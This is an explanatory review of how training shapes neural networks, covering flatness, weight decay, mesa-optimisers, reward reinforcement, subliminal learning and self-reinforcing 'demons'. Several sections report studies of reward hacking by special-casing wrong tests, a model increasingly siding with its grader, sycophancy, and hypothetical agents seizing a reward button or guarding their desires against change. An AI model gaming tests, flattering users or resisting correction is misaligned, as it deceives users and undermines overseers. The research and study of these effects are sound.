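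The same thing can happen wherever the gradient has no component pointing out of a region. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient, so it stays at zero. Two identical neurons in the same layer receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In either case the network behaves like a smaller one. Chen and colleagues prove that noise can attract training to such regions, which they call stochastic collapse. The product path u·v in the earlier example has the same form as their single-neuron model, in which collapse depends on whether the noise outweighs the signal in the data. Since w can fit the target alone, there might be little signal left to keep u·v from collapsing to zero.

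Chen and colleagues found signs of this in two standard image classifiers, which had large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. They also kept the learning rate high for different lengths of time after both training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, then lowered it. Longer periods at the high rate led to fewer distinct neurons and better final test accuracy. This fits their theory, but they didn't test whether the accuracy gain would disappear if collapse were prevented. Changing the batch size, which should also change the noise, had complicated effects that the simple theory doesn't explain.

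In reinforcement learning, noise also comes from the responses the network happens to sample. With group-based advantages, this noise disappears when every response in a group earns the same score. It can affect which solution the network reaches on the way to full reward, but it can't keep moving the network among solutions that always earn full reward.

### Weight decay

Weight decay subtracts a small fraction of every parameter at each update, even when the reward contributes nothing to that update. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters (the squared L2 norm) to the loss. Weight decay therefore favours the solution with the smallest norm among those that are equally rewarded.

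For the network w·x1 + uv·x2, a perfect solution with u = v has w² + u² + v² = 1 + (uv)². This sum is smallest when uv = 0 and w = 1, so with a small amount of weight decay both networks in the table would slowly move towards that solution. Their outputs on the new input would both fall towards zero, and the difference due to their starting values would disappear. Weight decay also makes the fit slightly less accurate. If λ is 0.01, the combined loss is lowest at w = 0.990 rather than w = 1.

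A network with a small norm is often simpler in another sense too. Chen and colleagues review theoretical work showing that weight decay pushes linear networks towards low-rank weight matrices, in which each layer uses few independent combinations of its inputs. They also cite work extending this result to deep networks trained on random batches. Researchers also use weight decay to explain grokking, in which a network switches from memorised answers to a general rule long after it has fitted its training data.

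### Does flatness predict good behaviour elsewhere?

People who think the optimiser selects flat solutions often also claim that flat solutions generalise better, meaning that they do better on examples outside the training data. The usual argument, which goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s, is that a flat solution tolerates small errors in its parameters, so we can write it down with fewer digits. That makes it simpler, and simpler explanations of data tend to hold up better. But Cohen and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on the edge of stability, said they were not claiming any connection between their measure of sharpness and generalisation.

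One objection is that sharpness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In the second network from the table, u and v are both about 0.88. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves every output unchanged but raises the sharpness from 5.1 to about 156. Dinh and colleagues made this point about neural networks in general in 2017. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the problem often arises when researchers compare models trained with different optimisers, of which Muon is a recent example. The objection weakens the case for using raw sharpness to predict generalisation. It doesn't affect the stability argument, because gradient descent with an ordinary step size couldn't settle at the rescaled solution.

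Researchers responded with measures of flatness that such rescaling does not change. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied two of them to several types of image classifier. It compared plain training with training that used weight decay, altered copies of the training images, or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat solutions. All three additions often led to sharper solutions, which often generalised better and gave more reliable confidence estimates. Among the networks trained without these additions, flatter ones tended to generalise better. The correlation that supports the flatness hypothesis can therefore hold among networks trained in the same way but fail when we compare networks trained in different ways. These results also show that weight decay and flatness are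 separate criteria, even though they favour the same solution in the small network above.

Theoretical results from the same period support this. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat solutions and the solutions SAM finds can generalise poorly even in convex problems, where optimisation is comparatively well understood. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that, for one class of networks, a generalisation guarantee covering every solution below some level of sharpness becomes vacuous once that level is high enough.

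A broader version of the hypothesis concerns volume, the size of the region of parameter space around a solution where the loss remains low. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, its volume is 2^N times as large, which is enormous even for 100 parameters. Training might then reach large regions simply because they fill more of the parameter space. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested this with networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. All of these networks fit the smallest set, so their losses on it are about equal. Fan and colleagues estimated each network's volume on that set by moving in 500 random directions until the loss passed a threshold.

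The networks trained on the small set had by far the largest volumes and the worst accuracy on new digits. Those trained on more data generalised much better but had tiny volumes, and training on the small set never reached them. The same pattern held for small colour photographs, but in two simpler tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, training reached solutions with smaller volumes than the alternatives. The volume estimates are rough, since they are measured only along straight lines from the solution and depend heavily on the widest direction sampled. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between networks are too large for these errors to matter.

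These results are stronger evidence that optimisers favour large, flat regions than that flat solutions behave well. In the network with inputs x1 and x2, the flattest solution may be right or wrong, depending on the correct output for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, which is missing from training. If that output is 0, the right solution is w = 1 and uv = 0, which is also the flattest, with a sharpness of 2. If it is 1, the right solution is w = 0 and uv = 1, whose sharpness on the training example is at least 6. The flattest solution is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the network and the training example.

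### Does training favour an inner search?

Some researchers worry that a network might learn to search for plans that serve its own objective, which could differ from the one its developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and argues that training may favour it because a general method for finding good actions can take less space than a long list of what to do in each situation. If this is right, the optimiser's bias towards simple solutions affects whether training produces a mesa-optimiser or another network that behaves identically on every training task.

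In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) objects that the argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a task, does not measure how long the program runs. A program that tries every option can be the simplest in this sense but too slow to be useful. A network performs a fixed amount of computation for each output, in a limited number of sequential steps, and training adjusts its parameters to make the best use of that computation. Search uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy. Vendrov therefore expects networks to learn collections of heuristics, except in tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

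John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) replies to Vendrov, who uses "search" for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Wentworth agrees that this is inefficient. But people plan a trip to the grocery store by finding a free slot in the calendar and then picking a shop near wherever they will be, rather than by comparing thousands of complete plans. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process can generate its own heuristics by ignoring most of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. It can also call itself on smaller problems, such as finding a route to San Francisco as part of a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. Wentworth thinks varied training should favour a compact process that accepts any goal,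 because it is useful for all of these subproblems.

In a comment on the reply, Vendrov accepted that general ways of producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect search, and said the reply had shifted his view substantially. But he thought the argument from self-calling applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly, and not to the transformers behind most language models. This objection looks weaker for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since they apply the same parameters for every word and can read what they wrote earlier.

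Wentworth and Vendrov still disagreed about compactness. Wentworth argued that a policy which needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that gradient descent with weight decay selects for a low L2 norm, which is different from a short description. He added that if large models had short descriptions, we should be able to compress GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that the region would be very large even if only half the directions were free, and that free directions need not line up with individual parameters that we could delete. Bushnaq also expected norm and description length to turn out roughly equivalent, and Vendrov said such an equivalence would change his mind.

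Fan and colleagues' volume measurements lend some support to one step in Wentworth's argument, that training tends to find large regions. They don't bear on the other step, that policies containing a search process occupy larger regions than collections of heuristics do. The local learning coefficient, a more refined measure of how quickly performance worsens around a solution, could help compare the two kinds of policy. *Searching for Search* (2022), a later post, observes that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks learn and no agreed account of what search is. Wentworth's definition suggests a test. If a network contains a general search process, replacing the goal it receives internally should make the network pursue the new goal competently without further training, whereas a collection of heuristics would have no such goal to replace.

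## The view that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it

If an update strengthens the reasoning that a network happened to use, then to predict the result of training we need to know what the network was computing when the reward came, as well as the rewarded behaviour and the optimiser.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner set out the best-known version of this idea, which concerns policy-gradient methods, in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought. The same bite and the same reward can therefore produce different habits of thought.

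Turner used this view to argue that trained systems probably won't pursue reward for its own sake. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts trash in a bin. The agent was presumably processing information about trash at the time, so the updates strengthen computations that recognise trash and pick it up. They don't strengthen plans to seize the button, because no such plan preceded a reward. Turner also rejects the argument that selection for high reward must produce agents that want reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for high reward equally selects for reaching red objects.

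Commenting on the essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task, so gradient descent should favour the first over time. Steven Byrnes answered that reward and task completion may coincide in the agent's early experience. The agent could then come to want task completion and, once capable enough, avoid situations that would change that desire. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if reward always differs slightly from task completion, as it does when people rate the outputs. Who is right therefore depends partly on how often the two differ during training.

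Turner has since dropped one of the essay's arguments, that ideas about reward would arrive too late in training to become central. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so updates can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. This concession fits the evidence from Højmark and colleagues that o3 increasingly sided with its grader. The concession doesn't affect the claim that updates strengthen the computations already in use.

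### When a correct reward could strengthen a bad habit

A language model that reasons before it answers produces one long string of words. The log probability of the string is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so if the whole response has a single advantage A, the update is

Δθ = α × A × Σt ∇θ log πθ(wt | s, w1, …, wt−1)

where wt is the word at position t. The words of the reasoning have the same multiplier as the words of the answer. Suppose a model considers cheating, decides against it and writes an honest solution. A grader that checks only the solution will correctly reward the response, and the update will make both the honest solution and the thought of cheating more likely.

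Over many samples, however, the reward limits this effect. In the toy model of reasoning about reward, a pattern became more common only while responses that used it earned more on average than responses that didn't. Likewise, if the thought of cheating sometimes leads the model to cheat, responses with that thought will earn less on average under a correct reward, and the thought should become rarer. It can still spread if it accompanies success for another reason, such as a model that thinks about the tests also catching more of its own mistakes. It can also spread if something other than the reward makes it common in the training data.

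### Training a reward hacker on honest answers

In 2025 Turner and two colleagues made such thoughts common by changing the prompt. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating particular inputs as special cases, and the researchers counted any program that did this as a hack.

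The researchers first generated answers under a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, chose honest ones and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 training examples. They trained the model on these examples without the prompt that encouraged special-casing, a procedure they call recontextualisation. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

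The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original, even though every answer in its training data was honest. When the researchers trained on the model's honest answers and kept the encouraging prompt, hacking became less common. The difference presumably comes from the reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the training set's reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the example with three numbers, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect test but then wrote a correct program.

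This was supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs, not reinforcement learning. Each update raised the log probability of a kept response, as a policy-gradient update would if honest responses had an advantage of 1 and all others 0. No update lowered the probability of a hack, and the model did not generate new responses during training. With the group-based advantages common in reinforcement learning, updates on hacks would have lowered the probability of the reasoning that produced them.

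An example with invented numbers shows why the change of prompt matters. Suppose that under an ordinary prompt, a model considers hacking in 10 of every 100 responses and hacks in 5 of those 10. That leaves 95 honest responses, and the model considered hacking in 5 of them, or about 5%. If it learns to match these honest responses, it will consider hacking about half as often as before. Now suppose that under the encouraging prompt, the model considers hacking in 50 of every 100 responses and hacks in 25 of those 50. That leaves 75 honest responses, and it considered hacking in 25 of them, or 33%. A model that learns to write such responses under an ordinary prompt will consider hacking 33% of the time instead of 10%. If it still hacks half the times it considers it, its hack rate rises from 5% to about 17%. Even if training on honest responses halves the chance that it hacks after considering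 it, the rate is still about 8%.

The same arithmetic can produce the opposite result in a model that already hacks a lot. If a model considers hacking in 90 of 100 responses and does it in 60, training on the same data should make both less common. The researchers saw this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which already hacked often before the training. In every model, training without the encouraging prompt still led to more hacking than training with it.

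Imperfect filtering seems unlikely to explain the result. A language model did most of the judging, so the filter might have let some hacks through, but the researchers also read many of the 146 examples by hand, searched for suspicious words, and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

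A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, something in the programs themselves would have to be responsible. Several readers guessed that the increase would mostly disappear, and the researchers agreed that the comparison would be valuable. Without it, the evidence that the reasoning caused the increase is the number of traces that discuss the tests and the fact that the effect appeared in several models.

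The researchers also reported that recontextualised training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the standard training kept the encouraging prompt, and a model trained that way can learn to hack only when told to. The better comparison is with recontextualised training on hacks. That produced the most hacking, so what the model did at the end of a response still mattered a good deal.

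A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reversed the contrast between prompts, so that the generation prompt encouraged misbehaviour less than the training prompt did. It repeated the swap throughout training, in settings where the reward could plausibly reinforce bad behaviour, such as deception or writing code only to pass tests. The models learned less of this behaviour, although the reward stayed the same. Together, the two studies show that the context in which a model generates its responses can increase or reduce the misbehaviour it learns.

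The original researchers tested only one coding task and its multiple-choice version, and they think their mechanism is almost certainly not why the most capable models hack today. They worry about other kinds of training that make a model reason more about hacking. A perfect grader of final answers might not prevent the hacking that results.

### Repeating the words without repeating the computation

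The perfect-labels experiment concerns reasoning that the model wrote down, while Turner's broader claim is about computations inside the network, which can differ from the written reasoning. A reader of the experiment pointed out that the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely, which need not be a change to the computation that produced them.

The small network from the discussion of starting values has output w·x1 + u·v·x2. Let both inputs be 1, with w = 0 and u = v = 0.3. The output is then 0.09, all from the product path. Suppose training rewards a slightly higher output. The gradient is 1 for w and 0.3 for each of u and v, so a small gradient step raises the output through w in proportion to 1² = 1 and through the product path in proportion to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. About 85% of the increase comes from w, which contributed nothing to the output before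 the step.

Turner accepted a version of this point in November 2022, when he added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that policy-gradient updates do not in general reinforce the computations that preceded the reward. In the revised essay, he claims only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that this shapes the agent's cognition. He suggests in a footnote that existing computations should still have an advantage, because an update can build on concepts the network already has. For example, a network that has learned to flee from wolves can easily learn to flee from all large furry animals.

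The revised claim is more accurate but makes less definite predictions. In the small network, the path that was easiest to change was different from the path in use. In a large trained network the two may often be the same, because a computation that strongly affects the output usually has large gradients, but this has to be tested in each case. Written reasoning is a more favourable case for Turner's original claim, because the training score directly includes the words of the reasoning.

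### How an update can carry a trait that nobody scored

An update can also change behaviour in situations unrelated to the training data, even when the training text contains no reasoning about that behaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers and train a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

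The theory assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters, θ0. Let the teacher's parameters be θ0 + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is a small number. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small parameter changes on the outputs for the number task. The teacher's outputs on that task then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size h to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

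δθ = hε · JᵀJΔ

The component of this step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

δθ · Δ = hε · ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, because ‖JΔ‖² is a squared length. It is positive whenever the teacher's change affects its outputs on the number task. A small enough step then moves the student closer to the teacher in parameter space, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. In its simplest case, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) assumes that the teacher acquired its trait in a single gradient step. In that case, Δ is also the direction that increases the trait fastest, so the student's step increases the trait too.

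Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its output on the number task is a, and its fondness for cats is a + b. Training the teacher to be fonder of cats raises both parameters to 0.1, so its fondness is 0.2 and its number output is 0.1. A student that starts from the same values and learns to match the teacher's number output raises a to 0.1 and leaves b at 0. Its fondness for cats is now 0.1, half the teacher's, although its training never measured fondness for cats. The argument requires a shared starting point because, in a network with different starting values, the parameter that raises the number output might reduce the fondness.

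The derivation covers only the first update. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later updates need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting parameters. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a full training run using a small classifier of handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits with the ten outputs. They trained the student, which began with the same parameters, only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

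Over 100 runs, the student reached an average accuracy of 55% on real digits, where guessing would give about 10%. On about 78% of steps, the gradient for matching the extra outputs had a positive component along the gradient for classifying digits. The two gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small effects accumulated. Kitkana and Arora then removed the component along the digit gradient whenever it was positive. Average accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well.

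This intervention gives direct evidence about the cause. The training score is the same with or without the component, so it alone can't explain why the student learned to recognise digits. A penalty that kept the student close to its starting behaviour early in training was much less effective, leaving accuracy at 49%. However, the network was tiny, and removing the unwanted component required knowing which trait to look for.

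### Does the starting point have to be the same?

In language models, a shared start seems to help a great deal but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They varied whether teacher and student shared their starting parameters and their earlier training data. Control students learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain among those students in percentage points. For Pythia, "different data" means the same texts in another order, and for OLMo it means another collection of texts.

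| Teacher and student | Pythia: share above controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: share above controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same start, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different start, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different start, different data | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far strongest between copies of one model. Sharing only the starting parameters also helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it gave no advantage over sharing only the data. All these transfer rates were well above chance, so the local theory can't be the whole explanation.

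Simple statistics of the numbers seem to carry part of the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in a sequence with one drawn at random according to how often the biased teacher used it. This destroyed any pattern within the sequences, yet 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

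Researchers also disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction added to them. In their experiments the effect peaked at intermediate sizes of the correction and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training. With no system prompt the figure was 13%, close to the 9% for an untrained model. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a small Pythia model with all weights trainable and plain gradient descent. LoRA is therefore not required, although the effect does look fragile. Africa and Mani (2026) left subliminal learning out of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* because they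 couldn't induce it reliably across models and datasets.

Subliminal learning could have contributed to the result of the perfect-labels experiment. GPT-4o-mini with the encouraging prompt was in effect the teacher, and the same model without the prompt was the student. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which fits this explanation. But the same data also led to more hacking in other models than standard training did, so the researchers concluded that the effect wasn't purely subliminal. The traces contain explicit discussion of passing tests, and a model could pick up the habit from training on that content.

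### When filtering explains little of the change

If a model learns from everything in its training responses, how those responses were produced may matter more than the rule that selected them. Africa and Mani tested this in consistency training, which rewards or selects outputs that agree with the model's other outputs and usually needs no human labels. They started with 108 models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, such as reward hacking or sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Most of their methods trained the model on new responses it had generated, sometimes after using a score to select among them.

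Among the methods that generated new responses, 63% of runs reduced reward hacking, but only 25% reduced sycophancy. To find out whether selection was responsible, Africa and Mani worked out when selection should matter. If a method draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a fault becomes more common when high-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and less common when they are less likely to. If the score is unrelated to the fault, selection makes no difference, however large k is.

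The measured relation was usually weak. In one case, the share of responses with reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% across score bands. The researchers also varied k from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Setting k = 1 leaves no choice to make, yet it reduced hacking as much, or nearly as much, as larger values did. At this setting, one method that scores responses by the model's own judgement reduced hacking by 22 percentage points, and another that uses the model's confidence reduced it by 17. The scores therefore explain little of the change in reward hacking. Africa and Mani think the likelier cause is that the generated responses differ as a whole from what the model would normally have written.

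Sycophancy is an exception. As a control, the researchers trained models on a single response per prompt, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by about 7 points on average, but sycophancy by only 0.7. Choosing the most confident response raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and asking the model to revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. The researchers attribute the increase to selection and scoring, although revising a draft is different from choosing among several.

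These results support a weaker claim than Turner's original one. They show that the source of a response can matter more than the score that selected it, but they don't identify which computations the training strengthened. A change in style or format could have the same effect as a change in reasoning, and Africa and Mani say that a complete causal account is still missing. Another of their tests suggests that the source itself matters. When they replaced some of the training responses with ones from the original model, before it had acquired the fault, reward hacking fell further. Responses from a much larger, more capable model made the reduction smaller.

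## The view that parts of a network compete for their own survival

Unlike the explanations so far, the fourth view requires the parts of a network to affect one another's survival. A component might persist because it affects the rest of the network, or the path that training takes, in ways that help keep it in place, even if the network would earn more reward without it.

### Patterns that capture a local search

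John Wentworth illustrated a general form of this idea in *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) with a ball rolling down a hill in a space with many dimensions. The ball's position stands for the parameters and its height for the loss. Gradient descent responds only to the slope at the ball's current position, so a small bump can keep the ball from a steep drop just beyond it. At first, bumps lie beside the path by chance. Sometimes two of them push the ball in different directions, and it continues alongside the one with the stronger effect. If bumps that steer the ball well tend to go on steering it, the ball ends up between higher and higher walls, and its descent becomes very slow. Wentworth calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon, though it need not be intelligent.

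He gives three real examples. In the first, chemical systems tend to move towards states with low free energy, but energy barriers block some of the routes. Some early molecules happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that made more copies of themselves, and life developed from that feedback. In the second, companies look for profitable actions, but managers choose among them partly by what makes managers look good. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates its managers, so that looking good depends even less on profit. The third is a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour.

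Wentworth did not settle when the feedback starts. He suspected that it needs a fairly rich search space with some structure, and asked whether anyone could quantify the instability. In a reply to a reader, he added the condition that a bump that steers the ball now should tend to keep steering it later. He wouldn't expect demons on a surface of pure noise, where the shape of one place does little to predict the shape of the next.

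It is also hard to tell a demon from an ordinary local minimum, a point where every small change makes the loss worse. Wentworth answers that a demon comes out of a selection process, in which the ball can follow only one of several patterns and tends to follow the one that steers it best. A reader mentioned EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering useful rules of thumb, in which one rule gained credit by listing itself as the creator of other successful rules. The reader concluded that this was probably just a local minimum, because nothing seemed likely to displace the rule once it was there.

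### A loss function with the feedback built in

A blogger known as DaemonicSigil tried to produce a demon with gradient descent on a fairly simple function. The loss in DaemonicSigil's *Tessellating Hills* (2020) is

L(x) = −x0 + ε · Σj xj · splotchj(x)

where j runs from 1 to 16 and ε is 0.0025. The intended direction is towards higher x0, because each unit of x0 lowers the loss by 1, without limit. Each splotch is a random mixture of sine waves, which forms a repeating pattern of hills and valleys. The coordinate xj multiplies splotch j, so the hills of that pattern grow taller as xj moves away from zero. All coordinates start at zero, where the hills have no height.

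Every step had the same length, with some random noise added. For about 2,500 steps, x0 rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Between steps 2,500 and 4,000, a combination of splotches reinforced itself and grew rapidly, though more slowly after step 3,500. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a local valley and x0 stopped rising.

A version with a single pattern shows how the feedback works. Let the only splotch be −cos(x0 − x1), so that the loss is

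L = −x0 − ε · x1 · cos(x0 − x1)

For positive x1, this surface has diagonal valleys in which x0 and x1 rise together. Under gradient flow, the coordinates change at the rates

rate of change of x0 = 1 − ε · x1 · sin(x0 − x1)

rate of change of x1 = ε · x1 · sin(x0 − x1) + ε · cos(x0 − x1)

While x1 is small, the valleys are shallow and the point crosses one after another. The slope pushes it towards higher x1 as it climbs out of a valley and towards lower x1 as it descends into the next. Because the point climbs more slowly than it descends, these pushes don't quite cancel, and x1 drifts upwards. The average drift is about 0.0025 per unit of time at x1 = 20 and about 0.067 at x1 = 100, so each increase in x1 makes the next one faster. Once x1 passes roughly 200, the walls are too steep to cross. The point then stays in one valley, where x0 rises at half its original speed and x1 rises equally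 fast, which makes the walls even steeper.

### Feedback without selection

The most obvious objection to the experiment is that DaemonicSigil built the feedback into the function. Moving along x7 strengthens pattern 7 because the formula multiplies one by the other, and nobody has shown that the loss of a real network has a similar structure. DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was contrived and provided little evidence about how common demons are.

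It is also doubtful that the run involved any selection among patterns. One reader reproduced the effect with a single pattern. DaemonicSigil then tried other random seeds, found some that didn't produce the effect, and took this as a sign that selection still mattered. The reader replied that in one of those cases the ridges were exactly perpendicular to the intended direction, so they couldn't divert the search. Perhaps the search simply catches on the first ridge that isn't perpendicular.

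The single-pattern calculation supports the reader's view, because the feedback takes hold even with only one pattern and so nothing to select from. The experiment therefore shows self-reinforcement, but not the competition in Wentworth's argument. One could test for competition by running the search on the same function many times with different noise. If it usually ended in the pattern that steers most strongly, regardless of which ridge it reached first, that would be evidence of selection.

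It is also unclear whether the result holds for large networks. One reader pointed out that a search is less likely to get stuck in a local minimum when there are many dimensions. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters. Another reader ran the experiment with 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 steps. The search seemed to be heading for a minimum, but the reader wasn't sure the settings suited the larger problem. Developers can also restart training from a saved copy, which a chemical system or a species cannot do.

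### Which frequencies survive in modular addition

An early measurement of competition comes from small networks trained on modular addition. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. If p is 59, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. A network can solve the task by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. On the circle with Fourier frequency k, the number t sits at the angle 2πkt/p. For p = 59 there are 29 such circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

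Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, treated these circles as species competing for limited resources. Their networks stored a vector En, usually of 128 adjustable numbers, for each input number n. The signal of frequency k is the squared length of

Fk = Σn e^(−2πikn/p) · En

and measures how strongly that circle is present in the vectors. The vectors start out random, so every frequency begins with some signal. After training, only three to five frequencies usually had a substantial signal, and the rest had fallen almost to zero.

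The researchers took 10 random sets of starting vectors and trained 50 networks from each, changing the other starting parameters and the split of the data. A frequency's survival rate, the share of these runs in which it was part of the final solution, had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal. To check that the signal itself mattered, they raised or lowered one frequency's signal before training. The frequency survived in nearly every run when its signal was set far above the others, and rarely when it was set far below. In another test, they gave two frequencies large signals and all the others almost none. The one with the larger signal always survived, but training sometimes revived a frequency whose signal had started near zero.

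Frequencies whose signals shrank least in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used both the early signal and this initial gradient separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if 3 to 5 of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will survive is right 83–90% of the time, so the classifier adds little unless the researchers balanced the two groups. The experiments that changed the signals are much better evidence.

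Ding and colleagues also fitted equations to the competition. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for a population of prey, x, and one of predators, y:

rate of change of x = αx − βxy

rate of change of y = δxy − γy

The products xy represent encounters between the species. A version for all the frequencies fitted the measured rates almost perfectly, but it had so many adjustable terms that it overfitted, and its errors built up when the researchers used it to predict a whole run. They dropped the products and used a linear equation instead:

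rate of change of x = Ax + b

Here x lists the signals of all the frequencies, and each entry of the matrix A gives the effect of one frequency on another. This model predicted the first 1,000 steps well, even when the fitting method set most of the entries to zero. Some of the remaining entries were negative, which suggests competition, and others were positive, which suggests cooperation.

The linear fit is weak evidence that the frequencies compete as species do. The equation has no term for encounters between frequencies, and its matrix is mostly zeros, which implies that most pairs barely affect each other. Many processes could produce curves that a linear equation fits.

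### A race in which the runners don't interact

Later theory explains most of the outcome without direct interaction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed the frequencies inside each neuron of a two-layer network. For one frequency, let α be its size in the neuron's input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the phases of the two. Early in training, when all the weights are small, these sizes change approximately as

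rate of change of α = 2p · α · β · cos D

rate of change of β = p · α² · cos D

Neither equation includes any other frequency. If the phases match and α is √2 times β, both equations reduce, after a change of units, to the same equation, in which a size x grows at the rate x². If two frequencies start at sizes 1.0 and 1.1, they reach 10 and 110 after 0.9 units of time, so the larger goes from 10% bigger than the other to 11 times its size. Each would have grown just as much without the other.

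Weight decay can then remove the slower frequency. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived similar equations from the statistics of the training data and concluded that weight decay acts as a survival threshold. In the simplified equation, weight decay of strength λ changes the growth rate to x² − λx, which is positive only if x exceeds λ. If λ is 1.05, the frequency that starts at 1.1 grows and the one that starts at 1.0 shrinks towards zero. The threshold doesn't depend on whether the network needs the frequency. When Wang and colleagues raised λ from 0.0005 to 0.001 in their own networks, training no longer reached a solution.

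The frequencies probably do affect one another later in training. Once some of them have made the outputs nearly correct, little error remains for the others to reduce, so their gradients become very small and weight decay dominates. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, this happened after about 1,000 steps.

The outcome also depends on whether we look at single neurons or the whole network. In the networks that He and colleagues trained with p = 23, the frequencies competed for neurons, and each neuron ended up with one frequency, but the 512 neurons together kept all 11. Most frequencies disappeared from the network that Ding and colleagues trained, possibly because they used a shared set of vectors and strong weight decay.

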